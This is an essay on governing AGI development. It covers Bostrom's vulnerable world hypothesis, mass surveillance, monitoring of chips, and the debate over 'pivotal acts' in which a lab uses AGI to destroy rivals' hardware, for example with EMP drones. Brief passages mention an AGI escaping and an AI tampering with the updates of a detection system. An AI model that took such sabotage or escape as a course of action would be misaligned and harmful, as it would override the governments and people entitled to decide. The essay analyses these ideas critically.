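Advanced chips are a bottleneck for AI much as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. But a bomb needs nearly as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for enrichment about fiftyfold, but that was a one-time gain that took decades. If AI's compute requirements fall threefold a year, they fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods. Japanese newspapers reported that a computer company run by Aum had paid a Taiwanese company about $300 million for computers and parts. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, that sum would buy more than 9,000 H100s, and a business that built and sold computers would have had an innocent reason to order them.

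Copying is a more serious problem with AI than with bombs. Khan's customers received designs but had to make their own uranium, whereas a thief who copied a finished AGI would need only chips to run it. Publishing a model is more like sending a deadly strain to anyone who asks than like publishing a recipe for anthrax. The model also carries much of its makers' hands-on knowledge, the kind of knowledge Aum lacked.

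The commercial pressure is much stronger as well. A country can forgo nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, and DuPont could stop making CFCs with little effect on its business. For OpenAI or Anthropic, more capable AI is nearly the whole business. Trade limits may not deter a holdout that expects AGI to make it rich without foreign customers, and paying it to stop would cost far more than replacing refrigerators. Safe, specialised AI could substitute for AGI for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but buyers who want a machine that can do any job will consider it a poor substitute.

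The greatest difference between these bans and a ban on AGI is how many failures the world can survive. Ten states got the bomb, the Soviet Union secretly made anthrax by the tonne, and illegal CFCs leaked into the air for years. The bans still did a great deal of good, because each violation did limited harm. If the first premise of the argument about holdouts is right, a ban on AGI that worked as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would end in disaster. Of the 31 states that developed the capacity to build a bomb, ten built one, or 32 percent. For a 90 percent chance that none of 31 independent actors builds AGI, each must have only about a 0.34 percent chance of building it, which is nearly a hundred times lower. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because several of the ten developed the capacity in order to build a bomb, and six had one before the treaty existed. Without those six,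 the rate is still four of 25, or 16 percent.

Yet the same numbers are also evidence against treating every capable actor as a likely holdout. Twenty-one of the 31 capable states never built a bomb, and hardly any of them had to be bombed or invaded. Most had reasons to abstain that other governments could strengthen through alliances, inspections and trade. This is better evidence for incentives than for persuasion, since an alliance is a reward and the prospect of losing it is a threat. But argument helped too, and together they left only a handful of states that had to be dealt with by harsher measures. A ban on AGI could similarly offer its members protection against rivals who break the rules, in addition to the supervised use of chips offered in MIRI's draft. The offer would have to be credible. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances in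 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

Persuasion may have an advantage with AGI that it lacked with nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect an unsafe AGI to kill them have a selfish reason to stop, while governments don't expect their own nuclear weapons to attack them. That reason is strong only for people who want to live in the world as it is. Shoko Asahara, who led Aum, wanted to hasten the apocalypse and taught that only his followers would survive it.

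## Preventive policing and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill millions of people but killed about twenty, partly because the worst weapons were too hard for it to make. Bostrom asks what would happen if somebody found an easy way to make them. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks luck, rather than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one yet.

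Bostrom's main example is an alternative history with "easy nukes". In 1933, Szilard realises that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He tries to persuade other physicists not to publish related work, but few will listen unless he explains why, which would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the president, the government would have to close university physics departments without giving a reason, and the students would try to guess it. Somebody would work it out and tell a friend or publish it in protest, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

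In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, after a few cities are destroyed, the government might ban glass, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

People who warn about AGI face only part of Szilard's dilemma, because hearing that AGI is dangerous doesn't teach anyone how to build it. But warnings can still backfire. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) thinks early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

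### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes it.
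- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on the most serious shared problems, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom counts it as devastation if 15 percent of the world's population dies or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. For comparison, output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. He thinks even people who are very suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

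Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time, or invent something that makes the dangerous technology harmless.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example |
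|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | A nuclear standoff in which it is safe to strike first |
| Type-2b | Very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk that causes a disaster by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" |

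Whether a destructive technology is too easy to use depends on how much damage each use can do. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same people could instead make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilization would probably last only a few years.

A Type-2a disaster doesn't require anyone with unusual motives. In the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that the other couldn't reliably find, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each government would have had a strong reason to attack before the other did, even if both preferred peace.

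Type-0 and Type-2a differ in whether bad luck or rivalry causes the disaster. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Manhattan Project physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance of ignition and had needed ten more years of study to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler wouldn't wait, which would make this a Type-2a case. In a true Type-0 case, the main actors would go ahead even if they could coordinate, because they would wrongly expect the benefits to exceed the harms.

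### When changing minds helps

Bostrom thinks the Type-2a danger could be greatly reduced if a few governments became more peaceful. A nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

Changing what people want would hardly help with Type-1, where even halving the apocalyptic residual might remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk. It isn't much more promising for Type-2b. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, and civilization collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of 1 percent or less would tempt that many people. If a campaign made everyone more altruistic, so that tempting half the world took a saving of 2 percent, it would prevent disaster only for technologies that offered a saving between 1 and 2 percent.

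He also finds the other familiar responses limited. Stopping all invention would lose so much that he would count it as an existential catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research makes more sense, but some dangers may have no adequate protection. Secrecy fails once other people make the same discovery.

### Two remedies, and a state that refuses

He concludes that civilization would need two new capacities to be safe from black balls in general. One is preventive policing that almost never fails to stop an individual or small group, including people whom no punishment deters. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate on vital matters, even when they have strong incentives to cheat on an agreement or refuse to sign it.

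Policing within states doesn't solve a Type-2a problem, because the government that controls the police has an incentive to do harm. It may even make the problem worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and propagandising their own people. Global governance can't stop a lone bomb-maker if no police force can find him.

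Even together, preventive policing and global governance would fail if a single state could refuse to watch its citizens. Suppose one person in a million would release a germ that kills billions, and every country except one has perfect preventive policing. If that country has ten million people, about ten of them would be free to release the germ, and like-minded foreigners would have a reason to move there. Other countries' police couldn't keep the germ out. Global governance would help only if it could compel this state to change its laws.

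Bostrom therefore thinks that in such a world it would be "unacceptable" for any state to lack continuous surveillance or something equally effective, even a state whose constitution protects privacy. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Yet the government of a state without these measures might be admirable in every other way and have no wish to build anything dangerous. Anyone hoping to establish worldwide policing by persuasion would have to convince this government to spy on its own people, which is much harder than convincing it that the germ is dangerous.

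### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extremely intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can observe them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of all the ways governments could use such a system.

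Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes this future price rather than deriving it from a design. He thinks a system this cheap would plausibly pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

Even a very accurate system would intrude on many innocent people. If the AI wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would look into the lives of eight million innocent people a day.

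Bostrom argues for considering surveillance early because it would take many years to build, and longer to win political support, while there might be very little warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. International agreement is also slow. Both Cold War superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

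A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on. He suggests designing it to run only when several independent parties agree, and to show each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If the apocalyptic residual numbered 8,000, this would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

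Bostrom leaves open whether the protection offered by the Panopticon would justify building it, though readers sometimes take it for a recommendation. The paper's summary says that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which is a claim about what protection would require. Bostrom says only that the hypothesis provides a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, that other considerations may outweigh this reason, and that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

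### Where AGI fits

Bostrom says little about AI in this paper, but in a note he gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world example of Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and letting a more reckless rival take the lead. That choice resembles the decision to test a bomb that has a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. The example fits a world in which only a few companies and governments are close to building AGI.

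As the cost of building AGI falls, AGI would move towards Type-1. Bostrom doesn't describe this shift, but it follows from his definitions if the number of capable actors keeps growing. The cause slightly resembles Type-2b, because each researcher who publishes a better training method benefits from publishing it and makes AGI only slightly cheaper to build. While there are few builders, governments can deal with most of the danger by agreeing with one another and inspecting some large companies. Once thousands of groups can build AGI, even governments that completely trust one another have to find the groups within their borders that would build it anyway.

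AGI still wouldn't be a perfect example of Type-1, because a Type-1 disaster depends on people willing to destroy civilization. If an unsafe AGI can kill everyone, a builder who wrongly believes his AGI is safe does as much damage as one who wants everyone dead. Suppose that 10,000 groups can build AGI. If one in a million wants to destroy civilization, the expected number of such groups is 0.01. If 2 percent are careless or overconfident enough to go ahead, there are 200. Both rates are guesses, but careless builders would still outnumber destructive ones even if the 2 percent figure were thousands of times too high.

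Careless builders, however, are easier to influence. They want to live, so evidence can change their minds, and most of them presumably fear prison. Bostrom's pessimism about changing minds in Type-1 cases concerns people's desires, whereas an advocate mainly has to correct a careless builder's belief. But the advocate would have to succeed with all 200 builders.

Policing AGI would also lack the public support that Bostrom assumes. He argues for the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as blowing up a city. There is no such consensus today against building more capable AI. Many people want the results, and many of those who build it think they are doing good. Persuading the public would therefore have to come first, or the police would be enforcing a rule that much of the population rejects.

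### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson responded to a draft of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage through means such as guns, germs and hacking, though many people in technology believe this. He quoted Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

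A reader of the post replied that thieves don't pay to build the weapons they steal. This exception is important for AI, because someone who steals a finished model pays nothing for its training.

Bostrom's hypothesis doesn't depend on a past trend, since a black ball could arrive without one. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok 2022) opposes Bostrom's remedies but shows that the historical record gives little comfort. If people have made a billion inventions, and each batch of 100,000 carried a 0.007 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity would have had about an even chance of surviving this long. At the same risk per invention, a future world that made three billion inventions a year would have only about a 12 percent chance of surviving a year. The true risk could also be zero, and we can't tell from past survival whether it is.

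For AGI, researchers have measured how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls. These measurements support the claim that more actors will become able to build it, although the rate is uncertain. They don't show that AGI would be catastrophic, so Hanson's demand for evidence is still reasonable for that part of the argument.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely scenarios can favour weaker as well as stronger government, and the two kinds are hard to weigh against each other. He objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of strong governance but not for new disadvantages. Bostrom says he nearly ignores the disadvantages partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. This is fair, but it means a government can't decide from his paper whether to build such a system.

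### Permanent tyranny and everyday freedom

A worldwide surveillance state might be impossible to remove. Tabarrok points out that states have caused many of the worst disasters in history. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. A world government that meant to prevent dangerous inventions for centuries would have to stay in power that long, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame minorities for its failures and suppress harmless inventions that might strengthen its opponents.

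Such a government would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI. The Panopticon relies on an AI that watches nearly everything people do and can send armed police to their doors. Tabarrok considers this a massive danger in its own right. His objection is especially serious if the system is meant to prevent unsafe AGI, because its builders would need an AI clever enough to recognise forbidden AI research but not so clever as to be dangerous.

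Bostrom admits that a world government controlled by a bad ideology could mean "game over for political progress". But he thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on numbers nobody has. If surveillance lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and raised the risk of permanent tyranny by 15, it would be worthwhile only to someone who thought permanent tyranny less than two thirds as bad as extinction.

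A reader of Tabarrok's essay suggested that the world might need unusually strong surveillance only during a temporary period of danger. Temporary surveillance would suit a halt to AGI that lasts until people know how to build it safely. But the officials who ran the surveillance would probably have a large say in deciding when the danger was over.

Surveillance has drawbacks even if it never leads to tyranny. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with the best case, in which well-meaning people run an accurate, global system that voters have approved. It draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need privacy to develop new ideas, and that surveillance pushes them towards "the mainstream and the boring". Trusting a friend might also mean less if cameras guaranteed that everyone behaved. Bostrom accepts that surveillance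 could make people more conventional, though he thinks it could also create trust between strangers and reduce the need for harsh punishments.

A real surveillance system would probably be worse than the best case. Once the cameras were in place, it would be easy to extend their use from preventing mass murder to policing ordinary crime, and a semi-authoritarian leader could use them against peaceful protest. People who wanted to cause harm would try to get jobs in the surveillance service. Everyone else might prepare less carefully for disasters because they believed the system would prevent them.

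Better design could reduce some of these drawbacks. The same post describes a method that compares encrypted lists of phone numbers, so that the police can find numbers that appear near several crime scenes without seeing any of the others. Nielsen proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would come with very strong guarantees that it protects people's liberties as well as their lives. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to make. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he has seen relatively little harm from it. But a system for stopping AGI would need the power to imprison people, which Apple doesn't have.

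Nielsen turns to surveillance because safe designs for superintelligence would help only if good actors built it. He considers surveillance a more natural monopoly than computation is. A government can hope to run the only large surveillance system in its territory, but not to own every computer there.

### Alternatives to watching everyone

Ćirković fears that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. If policing gradually became totalitarian, it would radicalise more people, and governments would respond with more policing. His alternative is deradicalisation, but it would do much less against AGI than against engineered germs, because most of the people who might cause a disaster by building AGI would not be in the residual.

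He also proposes mapping future technologies, like the "tech tree" in some video games that shows which inventions lead to which others. Such a map might let people identify the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there. People already know that AGI could be dangerous, but a map might show which lines of research would make it cheap to build.

Tabarrok would speed up technology because he expects nearly every dangerous invention to have an antidote, as engineered germs have vaccines. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time will get the black ball first half the time, but drawing both together avoids ever having the danger without the protection. A reader objected that discovering an antidote doesn't put it in place everywhere, and that a weapon may need to work only once. With AGI, the obvious antidote to an unsafe system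 is a safe one that is at least as powerful, so speeding up would mean racing to build both.

Tabarrok objects that bans can hold back careful actors more than reckless ones, which applies directly to holdouts. If governments banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers, companies such as GE and Hitachi would stop using it for nuclear power, but North Korea would carry on. Tabarrok still accepts that moderate monitoring of particular technologies could do some good, as it has with nuclear weapons.

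### Watching chips instead of people

For AGI, moderate monitoring would mostly mean monitoring chips. Bostrom thinks controlling materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are as common as glass and metal. For now, advanced AI chips are scarce, more like plutonium. An inspector can visit a data centre without learning anything about most people's private lives. Bostrom suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else could buy DNA synthesis machines. Cloud companies could rent out computing power in the same way.

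Bostrom lists three things that affect whether police can intercept an attack: how long the preparations take, how easy they are to observe, and whether they look different from activities that should remain legal. The first two make a large training run fairly easy to catch, because it lasts for weeks and uses as much electricity as a town. The third makes it harder, because a run that produces AGI might look much like one that produces a better chatbot.

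Chip monitoring can avoid intruding on private life only while building AGI takes many chips. If it took 10,000 chips today and that number fell threefold a year, one chip would be enough in 8.4 years. This would take about 3 years if the number fell 20-fold a year, and about 23 years if it fell 1.5-fold. Restricting research, as MIRI proposes, could delay the point at which one chip is enough, and monitoring the researchers involved would still be far less intrusive than the Panopticon.

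Once a home computer is enough to build AGI, monitoring chips is hardly different from monitoring people. The records would reveal people's letters, photographs and medical histories, rather than the company business that data centre records reveal. The government could instead require home computers to run only approved programs. That might avoid the need to read private files, but it would give the government power over everything people do with their own machines.

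Bostrom remarks that the authorities in his Panopticon wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens. The cameras might catch someone writing a program for AGI. They would be less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves, because nobody would need to sit at the keyboard.

His point about timing applies here too. Suppose chip monitoring works for eight years and a system that can police home computers takes five years to build. Governments would then have three years to decide whether to build it, while inspectors still needed to visit only data centres and few voters would see any reason to let them go further.

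## Whether one actor may enforce restraint alone

Some holdouts will not agree to stop, and few people would accept a worldwide Panopticon. This may seem to imply that whoever first has a safe and powerful AI should use it to stop everyone else. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch writes that he has heard dozens of people argue this. At least a dozen were serious and told him that laboratories should shut down their rivals by force "because otherwise it won't get done."

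One argument for acting alone starts from the premise that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. It also assumes that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. The argument's conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, perhaps with drones that carry small electromagnetic pulse (EMP) devices, which burn out electronics.

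Critch accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. His only amendment is that the danger arises if "the world", rather than the first group, lets other projects continue. Somebody has to stop the unsafe projects, but the argument overlooks the possibility that someone other than the first group could do it. The first group has to act only if no legitimate coalition could do so in time. A legitimate coalition is one with recognised authority to act, such as a group of governments enforcing a treaty.

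In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders sets himself a similar test. He would take steps towards a dangerous technology only if there were no better way. If he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to build the bomb. By that standard, a laboratory that planned to act alone while governments ignored the danger would have to drop the plan once they took it seriously.

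The argument also assumes that somebody has a safe AGI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Some defenders of pivotal acts hope a narrower system, such as one that only designs nanotechnology, would be enough, but they expect even that to be very hard to build safely.

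The lone enforcer could be a state. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government might take control of AGI development through the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts. A government has more right than a company to shut down laboratories at home, but that right does not extend to foreign ones.

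### When waiting would be too late

Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that the need to strike before a hostile AGI exists depends on whether AI makes a certain kind of attack possible. The attack must be cheap to prepare or easy to hide during preparation, and it must either beat every defence or let the more intelligent side win with far fewer resources. Nuclear weapons are hard to defend against, but they are expensive and conspicuous to build, so governments have been able to limit their spread. If an AGI could design an equally deadly weapon for a few hundred dollars, sanctions and inspections would probably come too late.

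Tyre thinks these conditions will probably hold, because an attacker can look for the one method the defender can't stop. Each new generation of AI could also create new methods. A reader objected that Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to demolish it. Tyre is unsure how to answer this, but points out that countries usually go to war to take something, not to annihilate their opponents.

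Byrnes (2022) is similarly pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He thinks good AGIs might fail to protect people from bad ones, partly because people wouldn't trust the good ones enough to let them try. He lists forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI among the few measures that might work. These are arguments for enforcing early, which a coalition could do as well as a single actor. Tyre writes that a single actor, a state or several states together could carry out the act.

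### What the plan does before anyone carries it out

Critch mainly objects that a laboratory does harm merely by planning to shut down the others. It would need staff who were willing to hack competitors, sabotage their hardware or threaten them. Such people would have trouble working with other institutions, and as the team grew they would start to distrust one another, because a new colleague with ordinary opinions might look like a traitor. If the team ever had a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a chief executive might wonder whether such employees would leave with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against him.

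As people changed jobs, rivals would hear of the plan to disarm everyone. They would fear for their own safety and race harder to get AGI first. *Who's Driving?* (2025) warns that states and companies might even launch pre-emptive strikes merely because they perceived a rival making progress. Knowing of a plan to disarm them would give them a stronger reason to strike.

In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that every plan causes problems, and that the choice should depend on which plan gives humanity the best chance. He thought a lone act was far more likely to succeed than regulation, and cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. In 2022, after a pandemic that had killed millions, there was still no international ban on this research. Wentworth later retracted part of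 his argument.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a more modest case in his comments on Critch's second essay. He argued that someone who thinks a lone act is probably unnecessary might still see a 10 percent chance that it will be needed. He worried that treating the idea as villainous would leave people unprepared for that possibility.

Discussing a lone act is much less dangerous than preparing one. Nobody has measured how much preparations would reduce or raise the risk of catastrophe, but suppose there is a 10 percent chance that only a lone act can prevent catastrophe, and a team that prepares one has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The preparations then avert catastrophe in 2 percent of cases. If they also frighten rivals enough to raise the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points in the other 90 percent of cases, they do more harm than good.

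Another commenter thought a laboratory's intentions would hardly matter, because its aligned AGI would talk it out of a bad plan. But rivals would have to trust in advance that the AGI would be aligned, and most of the harm Critch describes happens before the AGI exists.

### The same outcome from many actors

Critch still wants the world to change course, and he gives an "AI immune system" as an example. The system would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure. It would also use a network of non-nuclear EMP emitters to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

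Creating this network would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters, building them or installing them in their own countries. The finished network could be identical either way. Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because no group alarms everyone else by trying to do it alone.

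He offers the network only as a simplified example, and commenters found many problems with it. One, who had a career in hardware and software systems, thought such emitters would need explosives, so a false alarm would amount to a missile launch. If an American system detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, would it fire across the border? Another pointed out that adjusting the detector to destroy fewer harmless computers would make it miss more rogue AIs. A precise detector would probably need frequent updates, and an AI could tamper with the updates.

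Yudkowsky objected to the vagueness of Critch's plan. He had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought nobody could tell whether Critch's was less frightening until Critch gave more details.

A process also needs the agreement that holdouts refuse to give. A government that wants its companies to build AGI won't install devices to destroy their computers. Either that country stays out of the network or somebody forces it to join. The problem gets worse as more countries become able to build AGI, because each one has to install its own part of the network.

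Bensinger worried mainly about time, because he expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless an act or a process prevented it. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and feared that committees would slow them further. He compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty, and the lack of testing did much more harm than faulty tests would have.

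The ozone treaty gives some idea of how long governments take to agree. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. But they signed it only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so visible damage can speed up agreement. With AGI, the first visible damage might be fatal, although the accidents of 2026 show that smaller warnings are possible.

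The two sides disagree sharply. Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2 to 5 percent chance that it will be a process. A commenter who preferred gradual measures gave planned pivotal acts the same 2 to 5 percent chance. Neither had much evidence.

### A political question turned into a weapon

Whether anyone may build AGI is a political question, because a ban restricts people's freedom. A majority can settle it by passing a law and enforcing it on the minority, whereas a pivotal act lets a minority with overwhelming power impose its answer on everyone else. Critics therefore call a pivotal act a weapon, even if it destroys only chips, and people dislike being threatened with weapons even when the aim is to protect them. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* makes a similar objection, from the average person's viewpoint, to deploying AGI at all.

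Defenders reply that any policing strong enough to stop people from training AGI on home computers would also be authoritarian. This is true, but voters can't replace the management of a private laboratory the way they can replace a government that goes too far.

The word "act" also makes the plan sound briefer than it would be. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* points out that if someone burned all the GPUs, factories could make more, and that a delay of a few years or decades doesn't count as pivotal. The laboratory would have to keep finding and destroying new chips for as long as AGI remained dangerous. Another commenter on Critch's first essay objected that it would in effect have to become a world government.

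### Persuading the enforcers

Advocates could persuade enough powerful actors to form a coalition that polices the rest, a middle option between universal agreement and one laboratory acting alone. They would need to convince the people who could stop AGI builders rather than everyone who could build AGI. Critch agrees that humanity should be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. He objects only to AGI developers planning the destruction.

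Critch expects companies to persuade outsiders largely through demonstrations. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. A sceptical commenter asked what good it does to say "this is the UN's job" without any way to convince the UN to care.

Events in 2026 partly support Critch. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes figures showing that, by the evening of 28 July, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed the letter on pacing AI. A much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. Alarming capabilities thus helped persuade people to ask for outside restraint, but nobody was enforcing it yet, since the White House accord in September was voluntary.

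A coalition could also manage with a less capable AI than a single actor would need. One of Critch's commenters describes a trade-off between technical and political ability, which ranges from somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement and would need no political support to a ruler of the whole world who would need no superintelligence. Weaker AI is easier to align and test, so each government that joins makes the technical problem a little easier.

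The number of members the coalition needs depends on how well it can stop attempts outside their territory. The table uses the earlier model, in which each capable actor has a 2 percent chance of trying to build AGI and police want a 90 percent chance that nobody succeeds. The figures are for a coalition that stops 99.5 percent of attempts inside its territory.

| Capable actors | Share that must be inside if the coalition stops half of outside attempts | Share if it stops nine in ten |
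|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | None |
| 500 | 99% | 94% |
| 5,000 | Even 100% is too few | Even 100% is too few |

A coalition that can enforce restraint far beyond its borders can tolerate a large share of holdouts when 50 actors are able to build AGI, but only a very small share when 500 are, so forming one early helps a great deal. These are shares of individual actors, however, and persuading one government can bring in every laboratory on its territory. The few governments that control the supply of advanced chips matter most while building AGI still requires large numbers of those chips.

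Like a treaty, the coalition is more likely to form if it doesn't need every member. If ten governments each independently have an 80 percent chance of joining, the coalition has an 11 percent chance of forming if it needs all ten and an 88 percent chance if it needs any seven.

A coalition's members can bind their own citizens by ordinary law, but their right to restrain outsiders has to rest on something like self-defence, because someone who builds an unsafe AGI endangers people who never accepted the risk. The traditional test for self-defence comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces entered the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such force was justified only if the danger was so immediate that it left no other means and no time to deliberate. An AGI about to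 escape might meet this test, but by then a strike could be useless. To act earlier, such as against a half-built data centre, the coalition would need a looser test, which governments could more easily abuse.

A coalition has a stronger claim to enforce restraint if its members represent most of the world's people and obey the same ban. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would at least have to obey the limits they enforce. If members kept building AGI while bombing others for doing so, they would be protecting a monopoly.

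Courts and voters can restrain ordinary police, but nobody has comparable power over a coalition of the strongest states, or over the dominant superpower that Bostrom thinks might impose stability instead. The coalition's members could still divide its power among themselves. Suppose three independent bodies must all approve a strike, and each judges correctly 90 percent of the time. They would approve only one in 1,000 unjustified strikes, but they would also block 27 percent of justified ones. If two votes out of three were enough, they would make each kind of error 2.8 percent of the time.

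The bodies would need their own sources of evidence for this to work. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on a story that one defector had made up and told to German intelligence.
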